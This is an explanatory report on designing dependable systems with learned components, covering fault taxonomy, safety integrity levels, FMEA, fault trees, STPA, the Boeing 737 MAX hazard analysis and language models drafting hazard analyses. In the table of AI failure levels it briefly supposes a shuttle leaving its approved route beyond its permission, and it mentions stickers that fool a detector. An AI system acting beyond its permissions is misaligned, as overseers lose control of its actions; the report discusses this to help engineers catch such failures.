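# Designing complex systems for dependability, including systems with learned components

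## Dependability and what changes when a component is learned

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver a service that can justifiably be trusted. Computer engineers apply the term to the computers that run trains, aircraft, power stations and, more recently, cars. A joint committee of two professional bodies, the IEEE Computer Society and IFIP, began to settle the vocabulary in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave it the form that is still standard. The word "justifiably" matters because a system that has run for a year without trouble may have been lucky. It counts as dependable only if someone can give good reasons to expect the same next year.

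The same authors also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every real system sometimes fails. Engineers can still call a system dependable by this test, provided somebody has stated how many failures, and how severe, its users can accept.

Designing for dependability means finding what can go wrong, building in protection against it, and judging whether the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers developed the methods for doing this for parts that people design to a written specification. Many systems now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a driverless shuttle bus must brake for people in its path. Conventional software works the brakes, but a neural network trained on many labelled pictures picks people out of the camera images.

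### Five attributes, and a train that stops too often

Dependability is an umbrella term. Avižienis and colleagues place five attributes under it, and add confidentiality when security is also at stake.

| Attribute | Definition | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | it finishes its route without a breakdown |
| Availability | readiness for correct service | it is running when passengers want to board |
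| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | it injures nobody |
| Integrity | absence of improper alterations to the system | nothing corrupts its software or its map |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo modification and repair | a technician can replace a camera and return it to service |

The attributes can conflict. In an invented example, a train runs 16 hours a day, and its controller halts it whenever a sensor reading leaves any doubt about the track ahead. This happens ten times a day, for six minutes each time, so the train is available for 15 hours out of 16, or 94% of the time, and travels for about an hour and a half between interruptions. The train is very safe, but the halts make it much less useful. The operator then raises the threshold so that only one doubtful reading in ten causes a halt, and availability rises above 99%. But the train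 now drives through nine doubtful readings a day, or about 3,300 a year. If one in a thousand of those comes from a real obstruction, the train hits about three obstructions a year.

Two systems can also be equally available but differ in reliability. A single one-hour halt reduces availability as much as ten six-minute halts, but it interrupts the service a tenth as often.

Halting helps the train because a stationary train is seldom dangerous. Lecture slides from HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) contrast it with an aircraft in flight, for which stopping is catastrophic. Engineers call a system fail-safe when all its failures are, to an acceptable extent, minor. Whether a design qualifies depends as much on its surroundings as on its parts. The shuttle falls between the train and the aircraft because it can usually stop safely, but not on a level crossing.

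### From fault to failure

In dependability engineering, "fault", "error" and "failure" name three links in a causal chain, though everyday speech uses them more or less interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, a definition worded this way because investigators often have to settle for the best available explanation.

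In the shuttle the chain might run as follows:

1. The training pictures include almost nobody carrying a large umbrella. This gap is a fault, and it stays dormant for as long as the weather is dry.
2. On a wet morning a person under an umbrella steps into the road. The image activates the fault, and the network's output contains no person.
3. The planning software builds its picture of the road from that output. The picture now lacks a person who is really there, which is an error in the state of the shuttle.
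4. The planner keeps the speed constant and the shuttle does not brake. The error has reached the outside world, and the shuttle has failed.

Between steps 2 and 3, the failure of one part became a fault in the larger system. In Avižienis and colleagues' scheme, this pattern repeats at every level. The pattern also applies fairly easily to new kinds of system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies it to language models that call outside software tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the server that hosts a tool fails, the failure is an external fault for the program that called the tool.

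The chain can also break. If the next camera frame shows the person clearly, the network's new output may correct the planner's information while there is still room to brake. Most designs try to break the chain deliberately, mainly through redundancy, or having more than one way to perform a function.

A component can fail by delivering information that is wrong (a content failure) or that arrives too early or too late (a timing failure), as when the brake command arrives a second after it could have helped. Either kind of failure may come with or without a warning signal. Missing the person under the umbrella is a content failure without a signal, which is hard to guard against because the planner receives a normal-looking message.

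Engineers judge failure against what the system is for, which may differ from what its specification says. Suppose the specification requires the shuttle to brake for anyone standing or walking, and the shuttle runs over someone lying in the road. The shuttle has failed even though it complied with the specification. The fault is in the specification, and people may recognise it only after the accident. Avižienis and colleagues accept that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable". *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) applies the same broad notion of failure when it counts semantically incorrect text from an AI service as a failure, even though no server has crashed and no message has been lost.

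Documents define "error" and "fault" differently, so it helps to check the definitions first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's mistake is then the error and the resulting bug is the fault, which reverses the first two links of the chain.

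### Four means against faults

Avižienis and colleagues sort the techniques of the field into four groups.

Fault prevention keeps faults from getting into a system. Its methods include using strict programming languages, following design rules for hardware, and recording the faults in finished products and changing the development process that let them in. Fault removal corrects the faults that get in anyway. Engineers verify the system against stated conditions, diagnose any violations, correct the faults that caused them, and then verify again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

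Fault tolerance aims to keep service correct despite the faults that remain. The system detects an error and recovers, for instance by returning to an earlier error-free state or switching to a spare component. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, how often they will cause errors and what the consequences will be.

None of the four is enough alone, because people carry out all of them and people make mistakes. Designers need removal because prevention lets some faults through, and they need tolerance and forecasting because removal misses some. The tolerance mechanisms may also contain faults. Prevention and removal are together called fault avoidance, which aims to build a system without faults, while tolerance and forecasting are called fault acceptance, which deals with the faults a system still has.

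The classical scheme was weakest at handling development faults, such as design mistakes, well before vehicles used neural networks. Engineers can measure the rates at which hardware wears out and use them in calculations, but design mistakes have no such rate. Avižienis and colleagues reported in 2004 that the field considered it infeasible to evaluate safety numerically with respect to accidental development faults, and that assessors therefore relied heavily on how carefully a team had worked. Nearly all the faults of a learned component are development faults: gaps in the data, wrong labels, or training that settled on the wrong cue.

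### Risk analysis, mitigation and assessment

The four means classify what engineers can do about faults but do not set an order of work. *Design for dependability* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose senior author is the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, describes a process of risk analysis, risk mitigation and risk assessment. In *Design for Dependability and its Challenges*, a set of slides on the survey, Huang (2024) adds that designers should consider conditions outside normal operation throughout the system's life.

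Sifakis and Harel (2022) describe three steps in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. Risk analysis determines what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. The causes may be internal, such as a software bug, or external, such as misuse or a storm. Risk mitigation then gives each hazard its own mechanism to detect the problem, isolate it so that it cannot spread, and recover. Risk assessment determines whether the remaining risk is low enough for the intended use.

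Huang illustrates the process with a data-storage design. Engineers modelled the sequence of messages between the parts, defined faults and injected them into the model, and used a tool to generate code that a checker could explore. The checker found a path on which messages got lost, and the engineers revised the design. Huang acknowledges, however, that building such models takes a lot of time, that many engineers resist it, and that a reliable model does not guarantee a reliable system, because the model may not describe the system accurately.

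Liu and colleagues claim that existing methods suit small systems with fixed architectures, and that designers cannot address every risk at design time. They also claim that engineers need a common theory for model-based methods, in which they reason from an explicit description of the system, and data-driven methods, in which behaviour is learned from examples.

Sifakis and Harel supply much of the reasoning for the claim about size and architecture. In a static architecture, such as the controllers in a smart building, a fixed number of parts stay in fixed positions. On a road, vehicles enter, leave and move around, and the rules for how they interact depend on where they are. Verification techniques that work for static systems run into undecidability once the number of parts can vary, even when each part is simple. This means that no general procedure can settle every case, though a proof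 for one particular design may still exist. Parts that are safe individually can also cause problems in combination. For example, if four vehicles reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each strictly yields to its neighbour, they will all wait forever.

Sifakis and Harel base their case against relying on design time partly on the number of hazards. They cite a list for autonomous vehicles with 176 entries in nine categories. Those entries make 15,400 pairs, and a method that gives every hazard its own detector and recovery mechanism has to account for how they combine. The count is a measure of labour, though, and aviation has coped with a great deal of labour. The stronger point is that the list for a public road has no natural end, because people and animals will do things that no analyst wrote down. Sifakis and Harel conclude that protection against hazards of this sort has to come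 partly from mechanisms that act while the system runs. More recently, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) also calls for assurance at both design time and run time.

The call for a common theory arises because a system such as a shuttle needs both symbolic and learned methods, and at present guarantees about the symbolic parts don't extend to the learned ones. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of specialists, that symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules, are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned methods usually scale better to messy problems. As a stopgap, Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", which means proving the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. Most of the difficulty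 lies in defining what a correct learned part is, which they admit somebody must still do, presumably as a statement about probabilities.

### What a learned component is

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs. In a learned component, as Fraunhofer IESE's *Dependable AI* puts the contrast, algorithms create the function from data, and the software merely executes the resulting model. Training begins with a function $f_\theta$ that has many adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters, and with $n$ examples, each of which pairs an input $x_i$ with the desired output $y_i$. A loss $\ell$ measures how far an actual output lies from the desired one. The training algorithm searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

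$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For the shuttle, $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ records where the people in it are. The expression contains no rule about what a person looks like. Because of how engineers build or use such a part, it has four properties that disturb the classical process: no complete specification, opaque internals, errors on ordinary inputs even when nothing is broken, and behaviour that changes with retraining.

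**A learned component has no complete specification.** The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification, and nobody can collect every possible input. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about $10^{24,082}$ different values. Between the training examples, safety depends on the smoothness assumption that an input lying between two examples should get an answer between theirs. A conventional specification is hard to write because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels that a picture contains a car. This makes fault removal harder, since it begins by verifying the system against stated conditions. Without those conditions, engineers rely on testing instead, and the designers' job shifts towards specifying how much data is needed and along which dimensions (lighting,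 clothing, distance) it has to vary.

A reviewer can read a program and follow why it brakes, but inspecting a neural network's parameters does not readily reveal the reasons for its output. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It could do well on every test whose pictures also tended to show bears in snow. Engineers can look for the regions of an image that drive an answer, or replace the background and see whether the answer changes. These checks work best on shortcuts that somebody already suspects.

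A learned component's opacity matters more as the required level of safety rises. A good test record may be enough for everyday risks. But classical safety engineering often requires less than one failure in a billion demands, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot support such a figure. In conventional systems, the rest of the confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the design works, which is missing for a learned component.

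A learned component can make errors on ordinary inputs even when nothing is broken. Sifakis and Harel recall a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and the report mentions no damaged camera or crashed processor. Some errors of this kind come from the signal itself, since a distant figure in fog is ambiguous to any observer. Others occur because training minimizes average loss, which can be low even if the component does poorly on rare cases, provided those cases are rare enough.

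The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that do worse after moving from a university hospital to one with different patients. Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of patients at the first hospital, the overall error rate there is about 0.3%. If they make up 10% at the second, it is about 2.1%, seven times as high, even though the system's parameters are the same. The error rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the component. Forecasting methods that assign a part a fixed failure rate, as they might for a relay, work poorly here. Replacing a defective unit doesn't help either, because a fresh copy of the same network will make the same mistake on the same picture.

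A shuttle on public roads will eventually meet something new, perhaps a type of scooter that did not exist when engineers collected the training data. The National Academies regard a loop of detection, data collection and retraining as a requirement for systems in such open environments. The classical rule is to verify a system again after each correction. With conventional code, engineers can often trace which functions depend on the changed lines and concentrate on those. Retraining may shift every parameter at once, so a version that handles scooters better may handle wheelchairs worse, and engineers cannot tell from the change itself which behaviours to recheck. Test results from the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one. Sifakis and Harel note that makers of autonomous vehicles already modify critical software through over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering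 practice.

Specialists disagree about how designers should respond to these properties. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for learned components. They would trust such components as little as possible and surround them with simpler ones that check or replace them. The National Academies focus more on the learned component itself, and want developers to redesign it so that it keeps a verified level of accuracy under all its operating conditions. The shuttle shows why neither approach is enough alone. A guard can order the brakes on only after something detects the person in the road, and for cameras in traffic the detector is usually another learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this and accept that systems of this kind need some of both approaches.

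## Stating the required service and finding the hazards

Designers first have to decide what the whole system must do and how often it may fail, whether they improve a learned component or surround it with guards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A team can write down the definition and the conditions before it trains anything.

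### Service, operating conditions and failure target

The shuttle's service might be to carry passengers round a fixed route and to brake in time to avoid hitting any person in its path. "Any person" includes someone lying in the road, and "in time" makes late braking a failure too. The statement applies to whole encounters with people rather than single camera frames, because at ten frames a second, a detector that misses someone in one frame in thirty may still leave plenty of room to stop. The team should also limit needless braking, which made the cautious train much less useful.

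The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which designers intend a system or component to work. For the shuttle, it might be a mapped town route, speeds up to 25 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and rain but no snow or dense fog. *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, by Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, describes a similar step for factory machines. The procedure in the standard ISO 12100 begins with the machine's limits: its intended use, foreseeable misuse, lifespan, surroundings and the space it shares with people. For the shuttle, foreseeable misuse includes teenagers jumping in front of it to see whether it stops. Each limit is useful only if someone or something can tell when the shuttle has crossed it, so excluding dense fog, for example, requires a way to measure visibility.

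The failure target is how often the service may fail. In this illustrative example, the shuttle meets a person in its path once per driving hour and may fail to brake when needed at most once per million driving hours. A fleet of 100 such shuttles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, could then fail to brake once every two years and still meet the target.

Engineers express such targets per hour or per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. If demands arrive at a rate $d$ per hour and the function fails on a fraction $p$ of them, the failure rate per hour is

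$$\lambda = d \times p$$

With $d = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the shuttle can fail on at most one demand in a million. To meet the same hourly target, the limit would be one failure in 10,000 demands on an industrial estate with one encounter every 100 hours, and one in 20 million in a shopping street with 20 encounters an hour. A detector that is good enough for one route may therefore be far too weak for another, even if it recognises people equally well on both. The written statement should include the expected number of encounters per hour, alongside the weather and the speed limit.

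### Integrity levels

Industries group failure targets into levels and require more rigorous work at higher levels. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Slides from the 61508 Association, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), give the per-demand ranges below, and the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs publishes a table that also covers hourly rates.

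| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The British safety regulator HSE explains that the per-demand column is for functions that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and the hourly column is for functions that act more often or continuously. The columns roughly agree at one demand a year, where one failure in ten demands comes to about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ failures per hour, close to the hourly column's upper limit for SIL 1.

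The shuttle brakes for people far more than once a year, so its target belongs in the hourly column, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A designer who looked up "one in a million demands" in the per-demand column would wrongly conclude that the shuttle needed a system ten times more reliable than the best SIL 4 system.

Car makers start from the hazard instead. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers following the standard ISO 26262 rate the severity of the possible injury, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (how easily the people involved can avert the harm). A lookup table turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Unless a rating is zero, using the table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, with 3 the hardest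 to control. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

The shuttle rates ASIL D because failing to brake can kill someone (3), people step into its path on almost every trip (4) and no driver can intervene (3). With the same detector and an attentive driver who could almost always brake in time, controllability would fall to 1 and the level to B, two steps lower. ISO 26262 pairs ASIL D with a limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour for random hardware failures, so the shuttle's illustrative target is lenient by industry standards.

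In aviation, engineers sort failure conditions by their effect into minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The current US guidance, FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the depth of analysis by these classes. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which the training firm Sassofia (2024), restating the European guidance, explains as not expected in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The figure that goes with it is one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an overall objective of fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, shared among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

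$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

100 is an assumed round number, but the method is useful because it gives each hazard a share of a total risk that the public would accept.

Integrity levels have to cover design mistakes as well as worn-out parts. Slides by the standards body IEC (2022) define safety integrity to include random hardware failures and systematic ones, such as software faults. Because design mistakes have no measurable rate, a high integrity level for software mainly means stricter development and checking. This approach works less well for a learned component, because its behaviour is not written in code that a team can review.

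### Starting from the parts: failure modes and effects analysis

With the service defined, analysts look for ways it could fail. Morozov and colleagues write the answers to the three questions of risk analysis as a set of triplets

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its likelihood and $x_i$ the damage it does. Keeping likelihood and damage apart stops a frequent scratch from looking the same as a rare death. Analysts also need some way to come up with the scenarios, and four common methods approach this from different directions. The version of the shuttle used here is the simplest one: a camera feeds a learned detector, the detector tells the planner where people are, and the planner commands the brakes.

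In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts one by one, list the ways each can fail and follow the effects upwards. Part of the shuttle's table might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How the shuttle could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | sends no picture | planner has no view of the road | signal missing |
| Camera | dirt blurs part of the picture | people in that part may go unseen | check on picture sharpness |
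| Detector | output arrives late | braking starts too late | timer |
| Detector | misses a person | no braking | nothing in the detector's own output |
| Brake | does not respond | no braking | pressure sensor |

FMEA is good at finding single parts whose failure is enough to cause an accident, and this system has several. It is less good at finding dangerous combinations of failures, because each row covers one failure at a time.

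In the FMEA table, the row for a missed person accounts for most of the risk but gives the least information. A relay that sticks open does so in much the same way each time, so one row describes it well. "Misses a person" covers children, wheelchair users, people under umbrellas and people half hidden by a van, and each group may have its own causes and error rate. An analyst can split the row, but FMEA provides no method for deciding where.

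### Starting from the accident: fault trees

A fault tree begins with the unwanted event, here "the shuttle does not brake for a person in its path", and works down to the causes. An OR gate means that any one of its inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. If the inputs are independent and have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2) \approx p_1 + p_2, \qquad P_{\text{AND}} = p_1 \, p_2$$

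The approximation holds when both probabilities are small.

Suppose the shuttle's main brake fails on one demand in 10,000 and its emergency brake on one in 1,000. The shuttle has no working brake only if both fail, so an AND gate gives $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$. The camera and the planner's computer each fail on $10^{-7}$ of demands. Any of these three failures prevents the shuttle from braking when it should, so an OR gate adds them to give $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The target is $10^{-6}$ per demand, which leaves $7 \times 10^{-7}$ for the detector, or one miss in about 1.4 million encounters. At this stage the fault tree is used to divide the allowed failure probability among the components, and it shows how much the design depends on the detector.

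Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. If one power supply feeds both brakes and is dead on one demand in 100,000, the shuttle loses both brakes a hundred times as often as calculated and ten times as often as the whole target allows. The tree needs a separate entry for the power supply, which analysts will add only if they think of it.

Learned components cause two further problems. First, Morozov and colleagues note that risk analysts commonly assume safety-critical software is free of faults if its developers followed strict guidelines. An analyst who assumed this of the detector would leave it out of the tree. Second, errors can pass from one stage to the next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a primary error,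 such as missing a car in a sharp picture, from a propagated error, such as missing it because the picture was noisy. Errors in successive stages are then not independent, and a model that ignores this can underestimate the risk.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the detector misses one person in two million in clear pictures but one in 1,000 in degraded ones, and one encounter in 100 involves a degraded picture. Its overall miss rate is then about $10^{-5}$ per encounter, roughly twenty times the rate for clear pictures. The tree's entry for camera failure stays tiny because the camera never broke down.

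Measuring this in practice is hard because missed cars are not labelled as primary or propagated errors. An upstream error also makes a downstream error more likely but not certain. Pan, Zhang and colleagues therefore inject errors into a simulated vehicle at times and with probabilities they choose, for example by adding noise to images or deleting points from a laser scan. Such results can provide conditional probabilities for a fault tree, although they depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real road.

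### Starting from control: STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps: defining the losses and hazards to prevent, drawing the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, working out why each might occur, and deriving requirements to prevent them. In the shuttle's control structure, the planner is a controller, the brake command is a control action, and the detector provides feedback.

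*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which describes STPA for a medical robot, sets out the ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the brake command they give:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | a person is in the path and the planner does not brake |
| Given when it causes a hazard | the shuttle brakes hard on a level crossing and stops there |
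| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | braking starts when the remaining distance is too short |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | the planner releases the brake while the person is still in the road |

The last row shows what STPA can add. A pedestrian crossing in front of the shuttle passes behind a parked van. The detector correctly reports no visible pedestrian, and the planner releases the brake, as its rules require. The pedestrian then steps out from behind the van. Every part worked as designed, so an FMEA would have no failed part to start from. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems in general. To prevent this hazard, the planner must keep the brake on after the detector loses sight of a person until the sensors show that the path is clear.

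STPA is a worst-case method and does not by itself estimate how often an unsafe action will occur. It also treats the detector largely as a source of feedback that may be wrong, and does not identify which pictures cause the errors. The control diagram becomes less informative as training determines more of the design. *RL-STPA* covers reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. It finds that analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps because the steps no longer map neatly onto engineered parts. If one network turned camera pictures directly into brake commands, the rule about releasing the brake would not appear separately in the design for an analyst to read.

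### When nothing is broken: functional insufficiencies

When the sun is low behind a pedestrian, glare can wash out the person's outline in the camera image. The shuttle may then fail to brake even though the camera meets its specification and the network computes exactly what its training produced. Automotive engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function is inadequate for the situation although nothing has malfunctioned. Avižienis and colleagues define "fault" more broadly, and their definition includes this weakness because it entered during development. The car industry usually reserves "fault" for things that break, and analyses functional insufficiencies under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

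Analysts list the known limits of the function, then search the ODD for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose those limits. They judge how the vehicle would behave in those conditions and choose a remedy. For the low sun, the team could retrain the detector on pictures taken in low sun or add a sensor that does not depend on visible light. It could also narrow the ODD by suspending the westbound service before sunset. This last option requires no new technology, but it reduces availability somewhat.

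*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) analyses the hazards that five weaknesses of neural networks create in driving. The networks may generalise poorly to unfamiliar scenes, compute too slowly, be hard to explain, report physically implausible things such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, or change their answer after a small disturbance of the input. Better training can often reduce the weaknesses that come from poor data or labels, but those inherent in how the networks work are harder to remove.

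The team also considered how an attacker could exploit each weakness. A network that is sensitive to small changes may fail by accident, but someone could also put a sticker on a vehicle to make the network classify the vehicle as empty road. Looking for hazards and attacks together seems sensible, since one weakness in the detector can lead to both.

The five categories are broad, however. "Failure to detect objects in unseen conditions" is a correct entry in a hazard table, but the shuttle's designers could not learn from it that umbrellas are a problem. Resistance to explanation injures nobody directly, as Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes other weaknesses harder to find. Of the four methods, the analysis of insufficiencies adds the most detail to the FMEA row for a missed person and the fault tree's entry for the detector. Its main weakness is that analysts can list a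 triggering condition only after they have thought of it or found it in testing.

### Extending the methods to AI systems

Pan, Hong and Xie extend FMEA to cover more kinds of failure. They sort failures into four levels, and this report adds the shuttle examples below.

| Level | What fails | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | the model, its data or the supporting software | the detector misses a person |
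| 2. Operational loop | the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, even when single outputs look plausible | the planner keeps using an out-of-date map |
| 3. Agentic conduct | the system's actions go beyond what it has permission to do | the shuttle leaves its approved route to avoid a queue |
| 4. Network and governance | connections between systems, or the oversight of them | a faulty update reaches the whole fleet because nobody had to approve it |

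One incident can involve several levels. Pan, Hong and Xie describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no individual component appears to have failed.

For each failure mode, their FMEA lists typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and controls. One failure mode is "miscalibration", where a model's stated confidence does not match how often it is right. The signal is a wrong answer given with high confidence, and one control is to let the model abstain. An entry this detailed is more useful to the shuttle team than "misses a person" alone, because the team can see from it what to measure. Levels 3 and 4 matter most for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions with software tools.

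The proposed framework has little evidence to support it so far. The accompanying case studies analyse vehicle test records, a classifier experiment and a simulation of error propagation. They show that established statistical methods suit such data, but do not compare the hazards engineers find with and without the four levels.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method have one or two people try STPA on one threat. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards in that tool included an unlogged model call and a report emailed while validation errors were still open.

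### How a hazard analysis went wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, flight-control software with no learned component. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

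On the Lion Air flight in 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each time, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees.

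Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and had rated this hazard "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to the final report of KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, a major rating did not require a second sensor input, an FMEA or a fault tree analysis. Boeing had to carry out the two analyses only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. KNKT concluded that an FMEA would have been able to identify the dependence on a single sensor.

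The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, in line with official guidance, that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing checked the hazard in a simulator by moving only the stabilizer. The NTSB points out that in a real sensor failure the control column also shakes and warnings about airspeed and altitude appear. Boeing simulated none of this, so the pilots in the simulator faced a much clearer problem than the pilots in the air. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault and survived by switching off the electric trim, a step that Boeing had regarded as available but not necessary.

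The reasoning had become circular. Boeing kept the severity rating low because it was confident in the pilots, and the low rating meant it did not have to do the analyses most likely to expose the sensor problem. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it reassessed the hazard in the simulator and kept the same rating. An international review later found that the evaluation of worst-case sensor failures had been inadequate (reported in Bellamy, 2019).

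The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer as separate safety issues. According to FAA conclusions quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, the redesigned MCAS uses both sensors.

In STPA's terms, MCAS gave a command when doing so was hazardous and kept repeating it, even though the software followed its design. The shuttle's team could make a similar mistake by rating a failure to brake as mild because a remote supervisor can press a stop button. At 25 km/h the shuttle travels about 21 metres in three seconds, and the supervisor may have to sort through several alarms first. The team should assume no help from the supervisor in its rating until it has tested supervisors with the real alarms and causes.

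### Hazard analysis with language models

Engineers increasingly use language models to draft hazard analyses, and the models have been weakest at assigning risk ratings. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 industrial cases, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. The best macro-F1 score for the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) was 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before settling their differences.

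Asking the models to write out their reasoning first led them to wrongly rate more cases as QM. Among cases that experts had placed at ASIL A, B or C, the share wrongly rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These mistakes are dangerous because a rating that is too low removes later checks, as it did for MCAS.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk. But the best score on the chain of causes behind the hazardous event was 0.2 out of 1, and the models often left out critical details of the scene. These results are a reason for some caution about the models' hazard descriptions, which Wu and colleagues call plausible.

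Earlier trials found similar problems. *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, a 2024 talk at an MIT workshop, describes a trial in which engineers gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed broken parts, such as a faulty thermal control system, but no hazards in the form the handbook requires. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake. They found it unreliable without human intervention, but thought that a carefully designed collaboration between ChatGPT and human experts could do better than the experts alone.

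Direct comparisons of analyses with and without a model are less common, and their results differ. In a randomised experiment with 162 civil and construction engineering students, those who used ChatGPT recognised about 40% more hazards than those without it. In a small manufacturing case, Fraunhofer IKS tried a language model that could look things up in reference documents. It produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but the list was less complete than the one experts made alone. These results are compatible because students have more to gain from a list of common hazards than specialists, who already know them.

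A model's draft may also affect what the specialist looks for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who read the model's list first tend to adopt its categories, spend an estimated 60 to 70% of their effort checking it, and doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. The estimate and the mathematical model built around it are assumptions informed by research on automation, not measurements of safety engineers at work, but the mechanism is credible.

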